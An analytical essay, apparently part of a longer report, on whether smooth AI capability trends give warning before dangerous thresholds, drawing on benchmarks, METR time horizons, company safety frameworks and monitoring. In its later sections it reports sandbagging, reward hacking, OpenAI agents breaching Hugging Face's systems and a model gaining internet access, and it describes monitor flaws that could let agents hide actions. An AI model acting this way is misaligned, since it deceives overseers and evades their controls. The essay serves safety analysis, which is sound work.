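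However, seeing more models doesn't always make progress look steadier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump at Mythos. He thinks this argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

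The data come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to scores for unreleased models. According to a summary by Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

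These figures are good evidence that something changed at Anthropic, but weaker evidence of what. When METR added models from other companies, the ratio fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic had been behind in 2025 and was partly catching up, or that other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Scheme, which Globaia also cites, notes that a one-time jump fits the data just as well as self-reinforcing acceleration does. One larger training run could have produced such a jump. Outsiders can't investigate much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

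### When something besides training changes

Two releases can differ in base model, training tasks and thinking time as well as in RL compute, and companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to separate the effects of these changes.

The effect of the test harness is easier to measure, because a tester can change the harness while keeping the model the same. A harness is the software that presents a task to the model, carries out the model's actions, and controls how much of the history the model can see. The harness greatly affected how GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, performed on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

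ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so a model that solves a game with many extra actions doesn't get full marks. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results.

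| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). Switching to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% without changing the model's weights. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

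OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so Sol lost track of its earlier moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models deserve higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

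When Astra came out, many people repeated a misleading claim that scores had risen from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the first score came from the Standard harness and the second from the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points instead of 92. The Next Web admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

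Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger effect, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% in Strands' own harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves some caution. If it holds up, a model older than Astra could already do nearly everything the benchmark tests, and much of Astra's lead on the Standard harness would come from working better with that harness.

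ARC Prize's observations make this plausible. Astra wrote unusually precise notes in a compact shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. On a harness that preserves only notes, a model that takes better notes will score higher even if it is no better at working out the rules. ARC Prize continues to publish both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

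Thinking time matters too. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. A company could therefore produce a 45-point "jump" by changing one setting between two tests of the same model. But longer reasoning can't account for all of Astra's advantage, because with reasoning turned off it still scored 35.2%, more than Opus 5's official score. (The notes may have served as a kind of visible reasoning, so this comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

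Tests without any chain of thought support the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long people take to do tasks that are just hard enough for Astra to complete half of them when it has to answer immediately. That time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all the available tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra seems to have improved greatly at thinking it doesn't write down, although the test can't show whether this came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or something else.

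### A leap on one benchmark and a steady rise on an index

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. At its usual pace, the Epoch index would have risen by only about 7 points over the same period. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, quotes similar praise from ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt.

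Part of the contrast arises because benchmark scores don't rise evenly with ability. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. If a benchmark is far too hard for current models, steady gains in ability barely change the score. The score rises steeply once ability approaches the benchmark's difficulty, then levels off near 100%. Log-odds, used earlier for the chance of solving a single problem, partly remove this S-shape. The table converts four ARC-AGI-3 scores, all from the Standard harness, to log-odds.

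| Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the March launch | 0.5% | | −5.3 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.3 | −2.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | +0.5 | 1.4 |

Astra made the largest of the three gains in percentage points and the smallest in log-odds. Converting the scores to log-odds is rough, because an ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency rather than probability of success, and near zero a tiny difference in score makes a large difference in log-odds. Progress over the six months was very fast on either scale, but the figures don't show that Astra was a sudden break from the models before it.

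ARC Prize also found that once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize called this a "binary-like pattern", and had expected models to solve games while still taking many more actions than people. When Astra ran with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person in nearly all levels. A model therefore tends to gain most of the available credit for a level at once, when it grasps the rules, which would make scores rise steeply.

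The Epoch index smooths out such changes by combining more than 50 benchmarks. A jump on one benchmark moves the index only a little, and benchmarks of different difficulty start improving quickly at different times, as single problems can during training. A steady rise in the index therefore doesn't show that every ability improves steadily.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though values from before 2023 are very uncertain. In later Epoch data, which start with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

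Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says only that the acceleration in AI progress "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several possible curves to each of four measures of progress and checks how well they predict data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, "seemingly driven by reasoning models".

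That caution is justified. The estimated change in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models can't have caused all of it unless the date is off by several months. Epoch dates the acceleration on METR's measure of task length to October 2024, which fits the explanation better. The gap between 14 and 6 points a year is also suggestive, but companies have probably built reasoning models with their best base models and data, so reinforcement learning may explain only part of the gap.

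The index has since risen faster than its trend. Globaia puts the top score at 174 in November 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch fixes the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so the best score rose by at most 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new models and benchmarks, which can change older ones by a few points. A single high score at the end also strongly affects a rate calculated this way, and Globaia says the November rise may have been a one-off.

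*General capability*, an essay on how people chart AI progress, compares the index to IQ. In both, the statistical model determines the distance between scores, so the same number of points may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. The index can help show whether new models depart from an established pattern, but it can't show that ability, in an absolute sense, grows in a straight line.

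### Jumps in the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score. It is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. By April 2026 the longest horizon had reached roughly 17 hours. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth per year. But METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using, so the last part of the rise is the least certain.

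Time horizons can also jump when ability doesn't. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. An increase from 2 minutes to 30 is nearly four doublings, or about 500 days of progress at the usual pace. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30, even though both are tenfold increases.

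The human times behind the scale are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed much more. Including people's failed attempts at the tasks raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast horizons have grown than of how long a task any particular model can manage.

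AISI's version of the measure shows how a test can run out of sufficiently hard tasks just as models seem to improve suddenly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks its best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, at an 80% success rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

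AISI says it can't tell whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Its collection had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its horizon could be slightly longer than those tasks or much longer. AISI limited the model to 2.5 million tokens per task, although it allows up to 100 million in its attack simulations. Without the 2.5 million limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

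The pace of the last two years may not continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that time horizons have grown unusually fast because companies were expanding reinforcement learning (RL) from a small share of their compute. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. The figures up to November 2026 show no clear slowdown, though the Epoch index and time horizons also reflect many improvements besides RL compute.

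METR published new results that month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines skills needed for AI research, and its full title also describes them as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

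Most benchmarks, like reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rely on answers that a program can check, so developers can train most effectively on the kinds of task that are easiest to test. This affects how sudden a new model's improvement seems. A large gain on these tests may be real but carry over only partly to other work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's own research, its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These gains were rapid but less dramatic than the rise in ARC-AGI-3's best score, which went from almost nothing to 62.7% during the same months. The agents' results also varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models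 to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He finds that the length of research task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This is a serious objection to reading those extrapolations as forecasts of real work. But workplace data could understate progress, because researchers may give agents harder or vaguer tasks of the same length as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

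A fixed set of real tasks avoids that problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None met it, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch index. A pass mark like this is all-or-nothing, so a later model only slightly better than those two could be the first to pass.

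## How much warning do smooth curves give of dangerous capabilities?

AI companies also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Their safety frameworks list abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone with basic training make a biological weapon, and the precautions a model needs once it has them. Those precautions take time to build, so a company needs warning before a model reaches a threshold.

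Smooth training curves seem to offer that warning. The reassuring argument rests on four premises:

- Capability rises smoothly as compute grows.
- The tests measure the capability that matters.
- The company tests often enough to catch a model on its way to the threshold.
- Someone acts on the result.

If all four hold, a model can't become dangerous without first scoring just below the threshold on a test that somebody takes seriously. If any of them fails, the warning may come late or not at all, even if the training curve is smooth.

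### When companies counted compute

Anthropic once put numbers on this argument, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first version, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. Anthropic also aimed for a buffer large enough that a model without warning signs would stay below the threshold even with six times as much effective compute. Since the next test came at four times as much, this left a safety margin of 1.5 times (six divided by four).

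Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

Such rules can fail to trigger tests during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used less than 4% as much compute as pretraining, yet it raised the model's AIME accuracy about fivefold. A rule based only on compute would not have triggered any tests during the run. A three-month timer might not have either, because 512 processors could complete a run of that size in just over eight days. Counting the better training method as extra effective compute could have triggered a test, but only if someone had already measured how much the method improved the model.

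Anthropic loosened its rules in October 2024. It doubled the interval for fine-tuning improvements to six months, because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version of its framework, it said it wanted tests it could run more often, because advances in reasoning let it improve its models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run.

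### What the current frameworks promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, no longer ties tests to compute. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has on a date up to 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

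Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain in each report whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The policy sets no schedule for testing checkpoints during a run and no fixed margin below a threshold. This lets Anthropic use whatever evidence is best at the time, but outsiders can no longer check a number to see whether the company tested early enough.

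If a model finished training just after one report's cut-off date, it could be about seven months before the next scheduled report. Anthropic trains models faster than that. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. The duty to publish an extra analysis covers part of this gap, but it applies only if Anthropic decides that a new model is significantly riskier.

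OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Reaching High therefore serves as an early warning for Critical, though the gap between the two has no fixed size. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

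OpenAI has since added checks that start earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During training, the company also evaluates how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

Google DeepMind kept an explicit margin in the February 2025 version of its framework. It set an alert threshold for each dangerous capability, meant to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Because a safe margin depends on the pace of progress, the company also said it might test more often or move the threshold if progress sped up. Of the three approaches, this one follows the reassuring argument most closely.

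### How large a margin is enough?

Suppose a company tests for a dangerous skill, needs its precautions in place when a model scores 50%, and sets an alert at 40%. If growth is log-linear and the score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in compute, the compute between the alert and the threshold grows by a factor of

10^((50 − 40)/b)

The table gives this factor for three values of b and shows how long the margin lasts if compute grows tenfold every year. The last column assumes that the company tests at every fourfold increase in compute and that the model reaches 40% immediately after a test.

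| Gain per tenfold increase | Compute from alert to threshold | Time from alert to threshold | Score at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 times | 12 months | 46% |
| 20 points | 3.2 times | 6 months | 52% |
| 40 points | 1.8 times | 3 months | 64% |

With a gain of 10 points per tenfold increase, the model is above the alert level but still below the threshold at the next test. With a gain of 20, the model has already crossed the threshold by the first test that puts it above the alert level. The warning disappears at a gain of about 16.6 points. This happens without any jump, because growth is perfectly smooth in all three rows.

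A company also needs some of the margin to respond. If it tests every three months, takes a month to assess the results and needs two more to strengthen its security, it may need six months in total. The middle row provides exactly six months, as long as compute doesn't start growing faster too.

A margin gives less warning when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold, so a ninefold margin would last six months instead of a year. A similar speedup may already have happened. Scores on Anthropic's capability index began rising about twice as fast in October 2025, and at that pace an alert that would previously have given six months' warning would give only about three.

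### When a smooth trend speeds up

Several events in 2026 tested the argument. They departed from expectations in different ways, and the published evidence does not make a sudden jump in ability the best explanation for any of them.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects progress at twice the earlier pace, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

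In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

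Anthropic then changed its position, having been slow to recognise a faster trend. On 26 October it warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

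Some delay in detecting faster progress is hard to avoid. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and individual models score about 2 points above or below the trend. If the pace jumps to 29 points a year, scores take more than three months to rise 4 points above the old trend, which is roughly the gap at which the change becomes hard to dismiss as scatter. The research behind those scores happened even earlier. Acting on forecasts can recover some of that time, but outsiders then have to trust forecasts they can't see.

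Extrapolating from training compute would not have predicted the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it, and attributes most of it to AI doing part of the research. A direct forecast of AI's effect on research was also too low. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is below even the low end of METR's interval for the acceleration, 1.5.

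AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, then cut that estimate to 4.7 months. A fourfold increase that had been expected to take 16 months was now expected in less than ten. The revision probably reflects both faster progress and an early estimate based on too few models. Two later models exceeded even the faster trend, so cybersecurity is the case where a real jump remains most plausible.

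OpenAI's cyber levels give less information about the shape of the curve. The company treated a model as High in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first to reach Critical. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Either a steady climb or a sudden jump could have produced this change in seven months. To tell which occurred, outsiders would need scores from the checkpoints in between.

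*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, remarked that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high". OpenAI reached it less than 17 months later. The remark suggests that a reader who knew the field felt no urgency about the top level, though it wasn't a forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, provides a clearer case of a poor forecast. Its experts gave a median prediction of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. Sets differ in difficulty, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. The gap is only weak evidence that the model's ability jumped, because people can underestimate a smooth curve too.

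The evidence therefore supports the idea that capabilities improve smoothly better than it supports the hope that smooth curves would give warning. A trend line based on past models can look regular until shortly before its slope changes. Companies also do not rule out real jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment analysis.

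### Do the tests measure what matters?

The best tests of dangerous abilities resemble the danger itself. AISI's simulated attack on a company network requires a model to do most of what a real intruder would do, so success is hard to attribute to quirks of the test. If a model keeps failing at an early step, that is somewhat reassuring, at least until someone helps it past that step.

A curve for general reasoning gives much less warning. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems and also tested them on other subjects. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

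Their theory shows how this can happen. Training on mathematics strengthens the strategies that the training problems favour and suppresses the rest, and the surviving strategies keep their original proportions. In the simplest version, the model succeeds on a new task whenever it picks a valid strategy, so its success rate after training is

base probability of surviving valid strategies ÷ base probability of all surviving strategies

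Suppose the base model uses a valid strategy for some task outside mathematics 20% of the time, and two invalid ones 20% and 60% of the time. If training keeps only the valid strategy and the less common invalid one, the success rate rises to 0.2/0.4, or 50%. If it keeps only the invalid strategies, the success rate falls to zero. The mathematics curve could look the same in both cases, so a company that wants warning that a model can carry out cyberattacks has to test for that ability directly.

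Even a well-chosen test stops giving warning once models pass everything in it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on surveys, productivity estimates and trends, which are harder to compare with a threshold.

The threshold can also be hard to define. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic clarified that dramatic acceleration doesn't include a steady or slowing pace of progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might just continue, and it wanted to detect the start of self-improvement that feeds on itself. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the definition of the threshold changes between tests, a smooth series of scores doesn't show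 how the distance to the threshold has changed.

### Abilities that a test doesn't bring out

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, using better prompts, more attempts, longer reasoning, extra tools and sometimes fine-tuning. Astra's very different scores on the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show how much elicitation can affect results.

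Poor elicitation reduces the warning margin. In the example above, with a gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a test that misses 5 points of real ability triggers the alert when the model is already at 45%. The remaining margin is then a factor of 3.2 in compute instead of 10. If the test misses 5 points every time, the curve is lower but just as smooth, so its shape doesn't reveal the error.

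Anthropic's early rules set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. Since October 2024, Anthropic has instead aimed to match the effort it expects from people who might misuse the model. This standard is more relevant to the risk of misuse, but it requires guessing how inventive those people will be. Someone may also build a better harness after release, which can take a model past a capability threshold without further training.

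Models can also recognise when they are being tested. A model might then behave more carefully than in real use, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a research category, a label for areas where threat models or tests are still immature. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 report that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

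There are good reasons to doubt that a model is hiding a dangerous ability. To hide one for long, it would have to know roughly where the threshold lies and fail convincingly across many tests, and training usually rewards success. A developer could reward a suspect model for doing well on the dangerous task and see whether its score rises unusually fast. But a model that deliberately failed every attempt would learn nothing from this, just like a model without the ability. Fine-tuning on worked examples would be a better check because it doesn't depend on the model's own successes.

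### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do when it tries, and a tendency is what it does unprompted, or when doing something else would be easier. A training curve measures success on tasks the model is rewarded for solving, so it doesn't show how often the model would break into a computer without being asked.

The number of harmful incidents depends on both. If a model has N opportunities, attempts something forbidden with probability q and succeeds with probability s, the expected number of successful incidents is

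N × q × s

Suppose a model attempts a break-in once in every million sessions and succeeds in 20% of its attempts. If a company runs 100,000 sessions, the expected number of successful break-ins is 0.02. Now suppose the next version succeeds 40% of the time, and training has accidentally made attempts a thousand times more common. Over the same number of sessions, the expected number rises 2,000-fold to 40, although a capability test would show only that the success rate had doubled.

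Rare tendencies are also easy to miss. If a model does something forbidden once in 10,000 sessions, the behavior has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000 sessions. In a million sessions of ordinary use, it would happen about 100 times.

A model's tendencies can change with little training. Khalifa and colleagues found that a small share of cheating examples was enough to start reward hacking. If a faulty check rewards a model for breaking rules, the model can keep improving at its official task while it learns to break them, so its capability curve may not bend when the rule-breaking begins.

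In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Cyber tests could have shown that the models had the necessary skills but not, on their own, how often the models would use those skills outside the limits of the task.

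Companies do try to extrapolate tendencies. In its August report, Anthropic argues from experience with its earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models the report covers. This applies the reassuring argument to behaviour instead of ability. The argument is somewhat convincing, because successive models share much of their training and a company learns which problems to look for. But it is weaker than a forecast of accuracy, because there is no tested formula for tendencies like the ones for average pass rates, and Anthropic warns in the same report that tendencies might also change suddenly with scale.

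### Checks during the training run

The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI to move its checks into training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

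Small runs may well reveal a faulty check or an escape route that the large run would share, but they are less certain to reveal abilities that appear only with more training. Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues successfully forecast average accuracy. Neither group tested whether a small run can predict when a rare, dangerous skill will appear, and the long plateaus before some jumps suggest that a small run could miss such a skill entirely.

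OpenAI's other measure is continuous monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it covers.

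A run like Olmo 3's, where a step takes about 1,000 seconds, completes fewer than four steps an hour. Capability tests are often a hundred or more steps apart, so monitoring can respond to a sudden change much sooner. But monitoring only picks up what the model has already tried to do, so it gives no warning of a skill the model has acquired but not yet used.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers be required to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. A safety case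 would at least make a developer write down what it expects from a run, and later results could show those expectations to be wrong.

There is some evidence that these measures find problems. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found new flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several more in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. These findings show that outside testing is worthwhile and that a monitor can fail in ways its owner doesn't notice, but they don't show that anyone can forecast a dangerous ability during training.

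### Who acts on the warning?

Warnings have sometimes worked as intended. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and bring in outside experts. It had time to prepare because the High level concerns deployment, and the company could choose when to deploy.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development, so the developer needs a warning before the model reaches that level. OpenAI staff had already been training and testing Astra when the company determined, on 7 August 2026, that it might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its monitoring at once, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level 25 days after its first determination.

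OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it kept its most capable models out of training from September until 1 October. These decisions are the best evidence that a company will slow down when it sees a danger. But they came after serious incidents, so they don't show that OpenAI would have stopped a training run because of a rising test score alone.

Anthropic has made its response to warnings less automatic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It now promises to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and it hasn't yet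 matched them. Otherwise, it says it would strongly consider a pause. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may be true, but under the new policy its response to a warning depends partly on what other companies are doing.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, then said it was evaluating the implications. Its policy already lists some steps for this stage. They include ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of misuse or sabotage. If a Risk Report on a model that crosses the threshold omits information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must examine the unredacted version.

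Outside review can correct a company's judgement, as METR's did when it found that the public account understated the acceleration. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its November decision on. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback, arguing in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help others go faster and so increase the risk.
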